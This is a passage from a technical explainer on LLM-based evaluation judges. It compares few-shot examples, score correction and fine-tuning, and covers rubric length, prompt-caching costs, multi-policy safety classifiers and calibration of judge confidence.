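The models in this study date from 2024, and a current model might make better use of 32 examples or need none. But the size of the training set probably matters more than the models' age. Sharma and colleagues found that their judges kept improving with more training data, and OpenAI has reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labels can beat its judge that reads a written policy (see the next section).

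### Twenty labels in drug discovery

Many developers have far fewer labels. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, built a judge for ChatInvent, an AI assistant that helps chemists at AstraZeneca design molecules and plan how to make them. Five experts scored 30 of ChatInvent's answers on completeness, relevancy, clarity of structure, and staying within its intended scope. They scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the majority vote became the label.

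The researchers gave 20 of the labelled answers to a program that builds prompts from examples, eight of which appeared in the final prompt. On the remaining ten labelled answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where an error of half a point counts as half an agreement.

Ten answers with four scores each make only 40 scores, so the gain amounts to five fewer half-point errors. The test may also have been too easy, because the 30 questions came from 20 templates, reworded and filled with different molecules. Unless the researchers kept all questions from a template on the same side of the split, some test questions were variants of questions in the prompt.

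The prompt also could not include examples of every kind of failure. The experts' majority vote was never the lowest score for relevancy or clarity, so the developer had no clearly bad example of either to include. Before the developer added the examples, the judge was too generous on clarity. It gave a good score to an answer that was only an error message, because the message was neatly formatted.

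On completeness, the judge's errors all went the other way, toward strictness. It scored seven of the 30 answers half a point lower than the experts did. After the researchers added examples to the prompt, it did so on five, though that count seems to include answers used as examples. The researchers did not try adjusting the completeness scores directly, although a simple adjustment is well suited to errors that all go in one direction.

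### Translating the judge's labels into human ones

Score correction adjusts the judge's scores without changing its prompt or weights. The developer runs the judge on the gold set, compares its scores with the human ones, and fits a small model that maps the judge's scores to the human scores. The judge then scores each new output, and the small model corrects that score.

van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, used one of the simplest versions, a linear map from the judge's labels to human labels. It has a table of weights W, which they calculated as

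W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

Z has one row for each labelled output, with a 1 in the column of the judge's label and zeros elsewhere. Y records the human labels in the same way, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a tiny number that keeps the calculation stable. Because every row contains a single 1, each entry of W is in effect the share of outputs with a particular judge label that received a particular human label. The map then replaces each judge label with the human label that most often accompanies it.

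Suppose people and a judge each rate 100 answers as poor, fair or good, and the judge never uses "poor".

| | People say poor | People say fair | People say good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says fair (20 answers) | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Judge says good (80 answers) | 8 | 40 | 32 |

The judge's labels match the human verdicts on 6 + 32 = 38 answers. In the first row, the human verdicts are 60% poor, 30% fair and 10% good, so the map changes "fair" to "poor". In the second, they are 10% poor, 50% fair and 40% good, so it changes "good" to "fair". Agreement rises to 12 + 40 = 52 answers. But the corrected judge never gives the label "good", because the 32 good answers and the 40 fair ones had the same original label and the map can't separate them.

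Van den Burg and colleagues tried the map on 29 rating tasks with three models from 2023 and 2024. They usually fitted it to 100 labelled outputs and tested it on 300 others. For comparison, they put one human-labelled example of each rating in the prompt. The examples raised average agreement by 0.8 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1 points for Mixtral 8x7B, but lowered it by 1.4 points for Llama 3 70B. On individual tasks, the examples caused both large gains and large losses.

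The map did much better. The reported average improvement of 142% depends heavily on tasks where the judge began with almost no agreement. In one medical task, a nurse had labelled many questions "not medical" that the models labelled "non-serious". Translating one label into the other raised Claude's agreement from 6% to 80%. Claude's median gain over the 29 tasks, calculated from the published results, was about 5 points, and its agreement fell on four of them.

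Even the large gains may overstate what the corrected judges can do. When the three judges rated the fluency of summaries, they agreed with people less than 5% of the time before correction and between 79.7% and 80.2% of the time afterwards. Their agreement would be this similar if the map gave nearly every summary the raters' most common score. Such a judge would have high agreement but a kappa near zero. Van den Burg and colleagues report accuracy but not kappa, so their results can't rule this out.

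The comparison with prompting is also uneven, because the map usually had 100 labels and the prompt had one for each rating. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports a more even test, which put up to 80 labelled samples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt and used the same samples to fit a statistical correction to its scores. The examples improved the judge only slightly, and the correction improved it considerably more. The test used only one model and one random split of the data, but it held the judge, the labels and the test set fixed.

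A correction may use these labels better because it has little to learn. Eighty pairs of scores are plenty to show that a judge usually scores one level too high. A prompted judge has to work this out from the examples while also reading a long prompt and grading a new output.

### Why a correction cannot separate good from bad

A correction that uses only the judge's score can't separate outputs with the same score, so if a good answer and a bad one both get a 4, they stay tied. If the correction also preserves the order of the scores, a bad answer that the judge ranked above a good one stays above it. The correction can shift the whole scale up or down or stretch part of it, which fixes an offset or an unused end of the scale, but it adds no information about the outputs.

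Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *SAJA*, measured both effects on summaries that people had rated. Fitting a correction to GPT-4.1's overall score cut its typical error from 1.46 to 0.52 points. The score's rank correlation with the human ratings, which measures how similarly the two order the summaries, stayed at 0.60. The correction brought the judge's scores closer to the raters' scale but made it no better at telling which of two summaries people preferred.

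For a pass/fail judge, a linear map may be unable to correct even an offset. The judge in the first section accepted 80 of 100 answers when people accepted 60. People agreed with most of its verdicts of each kind, accepting 55 of those 80 answers and rejecting 15 of the other 20, so a linear map leaves both verdicts unchanged. Van den Burg and colleagues likewise found that the map made no difference to any of the three models on LLMBar, a task in which the judge picks the better of two answers.

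A developer can avoid this problem by asking the judge for a score or probability and fitting the pass mark afterwards, as long as the judge ranks most good answers above most bad ones.

### Giving the correction more to work with

SAJA partly avoids the limit by asking the judge for several scores in a single call, such as accuracy, coherence and fluency, along with an overall score. A small model then learns from human labels how to combine the scores. Suppose two answers both get an overall score of 4, but the first gets 5 for accuracy and 3 for fluency, and the second gets the reverse. If the raters care mostly about accuracy, the fitted model can rank the first answer higher, which no correction of the overall score alone could do.

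On the summaries, this raised the rank correlation from 0.60 to 0.74. A single expert's ratings correlated with the consensus of the other experts at 0.758, so there was little room for further improvement. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot replies, correcting a single score left accuracy at 78%, while combining 14 scores raised it to 86%. The judge's scores already captured most of what the raters cared about, but the judge combined them differently than the raters did. Cao and colleagues found the same when they reweighted 87 attributes.

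The method does not always help. On a set of conversations between people and an AI assistant, accuracy fell from 65% to 61%, though a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms improved. The number of labels it needs also varies. For summaries, the correlation was 0.78 with a fifth of the labels, compared with 0.81 with all of them. On MT-Bench, a fifth of the labels was still several hundred, but the judge trained on them ranked pairs slightly worse than chance.

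With the same correction applied to both models' scores on the summaries, GPT-4.1 reached a rank correlation of 0.72 and Qwen-9B, a small open model, reached 0.70. Kola and colleagues stress that Qwen-9B beat GPT-4.1, but they compare the corrected Qwen-9B with the uncorrected GPT-4.1, which scored 0.60. Most of Qwen-9B's lead comes from that mismatch, though it was also slightly ahead before either model was corrected.

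They also compared correction with automatic prompt optimization, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a judge's instructions. On about 1,000 labelled items from a private Microsoft dataset, correction scored 5.71% higher. They withheld the details for confidentiality, so it is hard to tell how well they had optimized the prompt. They did not test fine-tuning.

### Correction against fine-tuning

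Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, compared correction directly with fine-tuning, using the same base judges and the same labels. Their correction reads the judge's written evaluation as well as its score. The judge's last layer turns the evaluation into a vector φ, and a regression predicts the human score from it:

predicted score = φ · θ + w · b + c

Here b is the judge's own score, and the vector θ and the numbers w and c are fitted to human labels. If θ and c are zero and w is 1, the prediction equals the judge's score. When θ is not zero, two outputs with the same score can get different predictions if the judge wrote different things about them.

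One test used summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7. The researchers trained on about 860 labels. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus. The second correction in the table predicts the most likely rating instead of a number on a continuous scale.

| Method | Average squared error | Exact matches | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus alone | 6.35 | 16.8% | 0.32 |
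| Correction, predicting a number | 2.63 | 19.5% | 0.32 |
| Correction, predicting a rating | 3.24 | 22.9% | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.62 | 27.5% | 0.37 |
| Same guess for every summary | 2.87 | 18.7% | none |

The number-predicting correction has the lowest error because the researchers fitted it to minimize squared error. Fine-tuning trained the judge to predict the exact rating, and it did best on exact matches and correlation. Guessing the average human rating for every summary (last row) gives an error of 2.87, only slightly worse than the corrected judge's 2.63. Most of the drop from 6.35 therefore came from moving the scores toward the middle of the human scale. The corrected judge ranked summaries hardly any better than before, so squared error alone overstates its improvement.

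With Llama 3.1 8B as the base judge, correction was better on both squared error and exact matches, and fine-tuning had no advantage in correlation. So the better method depended on the base model and the measure, even with the same labels and test set.

Sahoo and colleagues also tested judges that choose between two answers, using two datasets whose labels came from language models rather than people. On the set with about 680 training pairs, correction and fine-tuning were about equally accurate for Prometheus (78.3% and 78.8%), but correction was more accurate for Llama (80.0% versus 72.3%). On the set with about 8,400 pairs, fine-tuning was more accurate for both Prometheus (75.1% versus 71.1%) and Llama (77.0% versus 63.5%). On that larger set, the corrected Llama judge was also less accurate than Llama comparing the two answers directly without correction.

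Having more labels favoured fine-tuning here, as it did when Cao and colleagues compared LoRA with reweighting. A correction has few numbers to fit, so it reaches its best performance with few labels. Fine-tuning can keep improving with more labels because it can change how the judge reads the output. The point where fine-tuning overtakes correction could lie anywhere between a few hundred and several thousand labels, because there are only two datasets and they also differ in subject and difficulty.

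Correction was much faster to train, taking less than one minute on the summaries with an A100 processor, compared with 14 minutes for fine-tuning. The 2025 paper emphasized cases where correction beat fine-tuning. A later version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), more modestly describes correction as competitive with TRACT, a fine-tuning method designed for numeric scores.

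### The missing comparison

The table shows which methods each study compared and what it held fixed.

| Study | Methods compared | Same base model | Same labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Examples, training | No | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Examples, training | No | Same pool, far fewer in the prompt |
| Granqvist and colleagues | Examples, no examples | Yes | No second method |
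| van den Burg and colleagues | Examples, correction | Yes | Usually far fewer in the prompt |
| *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* | Examples, correction | Yes | Yes |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Correction, training | Yes | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues | Reweighting, training | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies compares prompt examples with fine-tuning using the same base model and the same human labels. The soft-prompt study came close, but the hosted judges it used for comparison were different models and had no examples in their prompts. This gap exists because the models that use examples best are mostly hosted ones whose weights researchers can't change, and the models they can fine-tune are usually smaller. Open models are now good enough for someone to run the full comparison, using the same few hundred labels as prompt examples, as training data and for score correction.

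A developer can run this comparison on a gold set, but a small set often can't show which method is better. The smallest gap a test can detect depends on how often the two judges' verdicts differ. On RiceChem, five examples in the prompt changed whether Gemini was right on 86 of 819 verdicts, or about one in ten. At that rate, a test on 100 outputs can detect only a gap of about 6 points or more. Detecting Gemini's 2.7-point gain would take about 560 independent verdicts.

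Fine-tuning can also raise test scores by teaching a model a shortcut in the data. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. Before training, the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, was right on 51.4% of the records. After training, both models found the labelled step in at least 310 of 311 unseen records. When the researchers altered the records so that a boundary in the log no longer lined up with the labelled step, the larger trained model's accuracy fell to between 64% and 69%, and the smaller one's to about 2% or less. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 percentage points.

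Both models had evidently learned a pattern in where the labels fell. The larger one had probably also learned something useful, because it still beat its untrained version on the altered records. An ordinary split of the gold set would not have revealed this difference, because the training and test records shared the same pattern. Before trusting a trained judge's lead over a prompted one, a developer should also test both on outputs where an obvious shortcut, such as length or position, leads to the wrong verdict.

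## What happens when a judge must apply many criteria?

Rubrics can have dozens of criteria, and each criterion may need its own good and bad examples. The room these take up in a prompt is easy to calculate:

example tokens = criteria × examples per criterion × tokens per example

Eight examples for each of 25 criteria, at 600 tokens per example, take up 25 × 8 × 600 = 120,000 tokens. Some outputs are much longer. The log of an AI agent's work can run to 30,000 tokens, so eight labelled logs for a single criterion take up 240,000 tokens, and separate sets for all 25 criteria would take up 6 million.

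### What fits and what helps

The 120,000 tokens fit easily in the context windows of current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 million tokens for that model and 200,000 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which could not hold even the eight agent logs. All of these windows are far smaller than 6 million tokens.

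Long prompts can also cost more per token. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for prompts above 272,000 tokens. A prompt with eight example logs and a ninth to grade is 270,000 tokens long and costs $2.70 at the normal rate of $10 per million. Adding one more example would bring it to 300,000 tokens and raise the price to $6.00. Anthropic does not add such a surcharge for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

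It is much less certain that a judge makes good use of so many examples. Google's *Long context* advises developers to start by putting everything into the context window, because Gemini models learn well from long prompts. Advice for judges is more cautious. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the safety-tools organization ROOST, covers an open model trained to apply a written policy. The guide says policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, including examples, and that results are still reasonable at about 10,000. These figures come from early testing of a 2025 model, and a stronger model could probably handle more.

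The experiments described earlier don't settle the matter, because their prompts were far shorter. Anthropic's prompted judge for chemical-weapons content improved as the number of examples rose to 32, but the researchers had dropped every example of 1,000 tokens or more. When Khomiakov and Frellsen went from ten examples to twenty, scores rose by less than a point. A developer who plans to use 200 examples should therefore also test the judge with 25 or 50, and keep all 200 only if the judge agrees better with people when it has them.

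### Ways to shorten the prompt

The simplest way to apply many criteria is to make a separate call for each one, as the Autorubric toolkit does. Each prompt then has eight examples, totaling 4,800 tokens, and all of them concern the criterion being judged. Across 25 calls, the examples still total 120,000 tokens. The developer also pays to send the graded output 25 times, which adds little cost for a short answer but comes to 750,000 tokens for a 30,000-token log.

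The prompt can instead reuse the same eight outputs for every criterion, with 25 verdicts on each output. This cuts the examples to about 6,000 tokens. People must still give 200 verdicts, but they read eight outputs instead of as many as 200.

It is hard to balance good and bad examples for every criterion at once. If outputs meet each criterion 95% of the time, eight random outputs have a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of including no failure of a particular criterion. About 17 of the 25 criteria would then have no bad example. The developer could pick worse outputs, but to give every criterion four good and four bad examples, the average output would have to fail half the rubric. Outputs that fail that many criteria are useless as near misses.

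Retrieval keeps the full collection outside the prompt and adds only the examples most similar to the output being graded. Retrieving two examples per criterion would take 30,000 tokens instead of 120,000. However, the selected examples change with every output, which can make the shorter prompt more expensive than the long one (see the next part).

A developer can also condense the examples into written rules. When a prompt contains several policies, OpenAI suggests compressing each policy to 300 to 600 tokens, including one or two examples each of violations and acceptable content. At that length, 25 criteria take 7,500 to 15,000 tokens. Rules work well for distinctions that are easy to put into words, such as whether a paraphrase counts, but less well for conventions such as what counts as "some errors", which raters learn by comparing essays.

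Badly written criteria can make a judge less accurate than no criteria at all. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, with GPT-4o as the judge. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers, GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without criteria and 42.9% of the time with criteria that a model had written from the question alone. Its accuracy rose to 66.8% when the model had seen sample answers before writing the criteria.

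The researchers then refined the criteria automatically. If more than two of eight sample answers met a criterion, a model split it into narrower ones. They also discarded criteria that overlapped with others or favoured answers from a much weaker model. After they weighted the rest to avoid counting similar criteria twice, accuracy reached 73.3%. The rubrics grew from about 7 criteria to about 20, so a long rubric is not a problem in itself.

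Basing the criteria on sample answers did not always help, though. On a larger set of human preferences, GPT-4o scored 67.1% without a rubric, 64.7% with the criteria based on sample answers, and 73.7% with the refined criteria. A developer who condenses examples into rules should check the rules against labelled outputs before discarding the examples.

The last option is to train a judge, which removes the examples from the prompt. One model can learn all 25 criteria if each training record includes the criterion being judged, but it still needs enough labels for each criterion, and labels cost money.

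### Prompt caching and the price of training

A model processes every token in its prompt before it answers. With prompt caching, the provider stores the result of this work for the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt starts with the same tokens. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, so a judge's instructions, criteria and examples should come before the output to be graded.

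Caching input tokens saves money from the second use. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2.00 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones. Storing tokens for 30 minutes costs $2.50 per million, so one write and one read cost $2.60 per million tokens, compared with $4.00 for processing them twice.

Because of caching, retrieving examples for each output can cost more than including the full collection. On GPT-6.2 Sol, sending 30,000 newly selected tokens costs $0.06 per output, while reading all 120,000 tokens from the cache costs $0.012. Retrieval makes more sense when the full collection is too big for the context window or when irrelevant examples make the judge worse.

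For long agent logs, the developer should reverse the order, putting the log first and the criterion last, so that all 25 calls share the log. Storing the log on the first call costs 1.25 times the normal price of sending it, and reusing it costs one-twentieth of that normal price on each of the other 24 calls, for a total of 2.45 times the normal price. Without caching, the total would be 25 times the normal price.

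To compare this with training, suppose a developer needs 2,500 labels to train a judge, or 100 per criterion, but only 200 for the prompt. At 30 seconds each, the extra 2,300 labels take about 19 hours, or roughly $770 at $40 an hour. For training itself, OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1, $25 per million tokens, can serve as a yardstick. Three passes over 2,500 records of 700 tokens each would cost about $130. The total is $900, and the break-even point is

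number of outputs = one-off cost of training / cost of examples per output

The table applies this calculation to 120,000 example tokens. Prices for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and those for GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, come from an OpenAI price list. The calculation excludes the costs of storing tokens in the cache and running the trained judge.

| Prompted judge | Examples per output, no cache | Break-even | Examples per output, cached | Break-even |
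|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.96 | 940 outputs | $0.024 | 37,500 outputs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.96 | 940 | $0.048 | 18,750 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.24 | 3,750 | $0.012 | 75,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.012 | 75,000 | $0.0012 | 750,000 |

On the more expensive models, fine-tuning soon pays for itself if the examples in the prompt aren't cached, but it takes tens of thousands of outputs to do so if they are. If the developer condenses the examples to 10,000 tokens, cached examples on GPT-6.2 Sol cost a tenth of a cent per output, and the break-even point rises to 900,000 outputs.

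At such prices, the tokens a judge writes can cost more than the tokens it reads. In an experiment described below, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about 114 tokens per verdict, including its reasoning, when it graded whole rubrics. At that rate, 25 verdicts take about 2,900 tokens, which cost $0.029 on GPT-6.2 Sol, more than twice the price of the cached examples. A trained classifier that returns only probabilities also avoids this expense, which lowers the break-even point on GPT-6.2 Sol from 75,000 outputs to about 22,000.

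Fine-tuning through a large provider is also becoming harder. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and the GPT-4.1 models that existing users can still train are deprecated. A new developer would have to use another provider, or train an open model and pay to run it.

### Several policies in one prompt

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of trained judges (120b and 20b) that take their criteria from the prompt, so a developer can supply any written policy. OpenAI had first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that tool by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

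OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results of a test that put several policies into the prompt at once. A model got credit for a text only if its labels for all the policies matched the human-checked ones.

| Model | Texts with every label correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
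| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before safeguard training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before safeguard training | 32.1% |

The scores look poor mainly because the whole set of labels counts as wrong if any one label is wrong. If a judge labels each of k policies correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it labels all of them correctly with probability pᵏ. At 90% per policy, that is 59% for five policies and 35% for ten.

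OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, so the scores can't be converted into an accuracy per policy. If mistakes were independent, a score of 46.3% would correspond to 92.6% accuracy per policy with ten policies, or 85.7% with five. If mistakes tended to fall on the same difficult texts, accuracy per policy would be lower than these figures.

The measure also makes small differences look large. Assuming ten policies, gpt-5-thinking would be right on 92.0% of labels, only 0.6 points behind gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. The special training would have raised the 120b model's accuracy from 89.4% to 92.6%. On each of two public datasets that OpenAI tested separately, the same training raised the model's F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms, by about 2.5 points.

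Training a model to read policies helped more than making it bigger. The trained 20b model beat the untrained 120b model by 11 points on the multi-policy test, while the untrained 20b and 120b models scored almost the same.

Putting several policies into one prompt lowers the judge's accuracy. OpenAI reports "small but meaningful degradations" with each added policy but gives no figures, and recommends testing the judge with policies added and removed. A developer can do this on a gold set by comparing the judge's accuracy on a criterion when it is alone in the prompt with its accuracy when the other 24 are included.

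OpenAI names two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its reasoning from the policy, and it is slow and expensive to run on everything a platform handles. OpenAI itself combines both kinds of judge. Small trained classifiers first pick out content that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner then applies the detailed policy to it. Even so, this kind of reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

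### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric?

The main argument for scoring each criterion in a separate call is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. People who rate someone on several qualities tend to let a general impression influence every rating. A judge that reads a whole rubric could do the same, for example by giving a badly written chemistry answer a low score for accuracy even though its facts are correct. It could also confuse similar criteria, such as coherence and clarity.

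The halo effect matters because it makes the judge's mistakes move together. Shen and colleagues show how this limits a score that adds up many criteria. Suppose each of m criteria, on average, favours the better of two answers by μ, with noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two criteria has correlation ρ. With equal weights, the strength of the combined signal is

m μ² / ( σ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ] )

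Using 25 criteria gives 25 times the signal of one if their noise is independent, but only 25/13, or about 1.9, times if the noise correlation ρ between criteria is 0.5. A long rubric therefore adds little when a single impression influences all of a judge's verdicts.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested both ways of judging in September 2026, in the study of decision models that supplied the essay results in the first section. They used nine collections of outputs with human labels, requiring 5,003 verdicts in total. Three inexpensive language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded everything twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. They also tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which are trained classifiers that read all the criteria in one request and return only a probability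 for each permitted answer. No judge received any examples.

The table shows results on five collections. Figures for the three language models are in the order Luna, Gemini, DeepSeek. The last column shows how many points each model's accuracy changed when it read the whole rubric at once.

| Outputs | Criteria per output | Jev | Decider | Language models, one criterion per call | Change with whole rubric |
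|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 2.0 | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4%, 79.6%, 76.4% | +0.5, +0.5, +0.2 |
| Answers to everyday questions | 3 | 68.7% | 69.5% | 71.6%, 67.4%, 65.0% | −5.3, −1.4, +2.6 |
| Assistant replies | 4 | 48.6% | 63.1% | 39.2%, 54.6%, 46.8% | 0.0, −4.5, +2.5 |
| Learner essays | 6 | 13.4% | 47.1% | 14.1%, 29.8%, 15.0% | +5.9, +6.1, −1.5 |
| Chemistry answers | 6.8 | 81.0% | 80.3% | 77.8%, 76.1%, 79.2% | −0.9, +0.7, +2.2 |

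Judging each criterion in a separate call had no general advantage. Across all nine collections, Luna did 1.5 points better with the whole rubric, Gemini 1.4 and DeepSeek 0.3. With the essays excluded, Luna and Gemini did slightly worse with the whole rubric and DeepSeek did slightly better. Of the 27 differences, one per judge and collection, only Luna's and Gemini's gains on the essays remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The collection with the most criteria, ten per dialogue, also showed no clear pattern.

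Switching methods did change many individual verdicts. Luna and DeepSeek each gave a different verdict on nearly a quarter of all items, and Gemini did on 12%. Some of this was randomness, because repeating the same whole-rubric calls changed 7% to 14% of verdicts. On the repeated items, switching methods changed 4 to 10 percentage points more verdicts than repeating the calls did. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so model updates may also have contributed. A developer who has validated a judge with one method should test it again before switching to the other.

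Luna's essay scores may reflect a halo effect, in which a general impression makes scores for different qualities more alike. When it scored each quality in a separate call, Luna matched the human label 44.6% of the time for cohesion but only 7.8% to 13.2% of the time for phraseology, vocabulary and syntax. When it was given the whole rubric, agreement fell to 32.6% for cohesion and rose to between 19.4% and 30.6% for the other three. A halo effect could still raise overall accuracy, because strong writers of English tend to do well on all these qualities. The researchers did not test this explanation.

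Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the cost came from reasoning about every criterion and explaining every verdict, which the judges had to do either way. Caching also reduced Luna's cost, but only for the standard instructions at the start of each prompt. The criterion came before the output being judged, so that output was charged again with every call.

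These results apply to short rubrics without examples. With 25 criteria and eight examples for each, a judge that scores the whole rubric in one call has to pick out the eight relevant examples from 200 for each criterion. A bad example for one criterion might also make the judge stricter on others. Scoring each criterion in a separate call avoids both problems and lets the developer balance the examples for each criterion. No one has tested whether this makes the judge more accurate.

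### Trained classifiers with the same blind spots

The decision models were far cheaper than the language models. Jev gave all 5,003 verdicts for about six cents, and the Decider cost slightly less. With separate calls, Luna cost 29 times as much as Jev, DeepSeek 66 times and Gemini 325 times. With whole rubrics, they cost 16, 54 and 182 times as much.

Jev and the Decider were often about as accurate as language models that used separate calls. In 27 comparisons, Jev was significantly better in four and worse in four, while the Decider was better in eight and worse in five. The Decider led on assistant replies, but its training data included labels from the same dataset, which may have helped it. On that dataset, a program that gave a fixed score for each criterion without reading the replies would have been right 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the language models.

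Language models often repeated the decision models' most confident errors, even though the two kinds of model work very differently. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident from each of the seven collections with graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on these items, about twice the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the rate was 86.5%. Having the language models read whole rubrics, or using more expensive models, made little difference.

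This limits the benefit of combining judges. A developer can let a decision model answer first and pass its uncertain verdicts to a language model. Doing so often cut costs by more than half, but with the inexpensive language models it never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 points over the best single judge. For the same reason, agreement between two judges is weak evidence in safety work that both are right.

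One possible cause is that none of the judges knew the raters' unwritten conventions. Changing the model or using a separate call for each criterion would not teach the judges these conventions, but labelled examples might. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing this by giving the judges sample essays for each level, but they have not done so.

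## Does either method make a judge's confidence trustworthy?

Neither method reliably makes a judge's confidence trustworthy. Examples in the prompt usually improve a judge's accuracy more than its calibration, and the effect of fine-tuning depends on the training objective. Developers use confidence to decide which verdicts to accept automatically and which to send to a person or a stronger judge, so mistakes made with high confidence go unchecked.

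In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo judge pairs of summaries. They wanted the accepted verdicts to match the majority of human annotators at least 90% of the time, so they accepted every verdict the model gave with at least 90% confidence. The accepted verdicts reached that target in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

### Two ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The developer sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

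ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × | accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence each and is right on 70. The verdicts all fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. The Brier score is 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25, which is what the judge would get by giving 50% confidence every time. The table compares this judge with two others that are also right on 70 verdicts.

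| Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every verdict | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% on every verdict | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 50 verdicts (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 |

The second judge has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for choosing which verdicts to check. The third judge's confidence can be used to find the half of the verdicts that contains most of the mistakes, and only the Brier score reflects this advantage.

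A judge can match human averages and still be overconfident. If the first judge's false accepts and false rejects cancelled out, its offset would be zero, but its confidence would still be 20 points too high. Being as accurate as a person doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Earlier studies found that GPT-4 agreed with human majorities about as often as an average annotator did. In experiments by Jung and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo matched the majority on 72.4% of pairs of chatbot replies, with an ECE of 0.217. If all of that calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 94%.

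### Where the figure comes from

A judge's confidence can be calculated from the probabilities of its verdict tokens. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, its confidence in A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. This takes no extra computation, but many hosted models return few or no token probabilities.

A developer can also run the judge ten times and use the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as the confidence score. This costs ten times as much, and a judge that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. The cheapest option with a hosted model is to ask the judge to state its confidence as a number, although the wording of the request can affect that number.

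Finally, a classifier can be trained to output a probability directly, as the decision models in the previous section do. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report an ECE of 0.074 for their company's model and 0.141 for token probabilities from the same underlying language model.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the first three sources on JudgeBench's difficult answer pairs. GPT-4o was right on about half the pairs and was poorly calibrated with all three sources. Its ECE was 0.39 with a stated number, 0.45 with token probabilities and 0.47 with repeated sampling. The two most accurate of the 14 models tested were right on about 77% of pairs and had an ECE of about 0.12 with stated numbers.

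Better models don't always give more reliable confidence, though. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 general questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

### Temperature scaling

If a judge is consistently overconfident, a developer can shrink its confidence with a single number T, called the temperature:

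corrected confidence = σ( ln( p / (1 − p) ) / T )

Here p is the original confidence, and σ is the function from the section on training that turns a log-odds value back into a probability. For the judge that gives 90% and is right 70% of the time, T should be about 2.6. The same T would turn 99% into 85% and 60% into 54%. It leaves 50% unchanged, so it never changes which of two verdicts the judge prefers. Like any correction that preserves the order of confidence values, it can't help a judge that is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct verdicts.

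The developer chooses the T that makes the observed outcomes most likely on a set of labelled outputs, which should not include any used to train the judge. The judge may be right on nearly all of its training outputs, which would make its high confidence look justified and leave T too close to 1.

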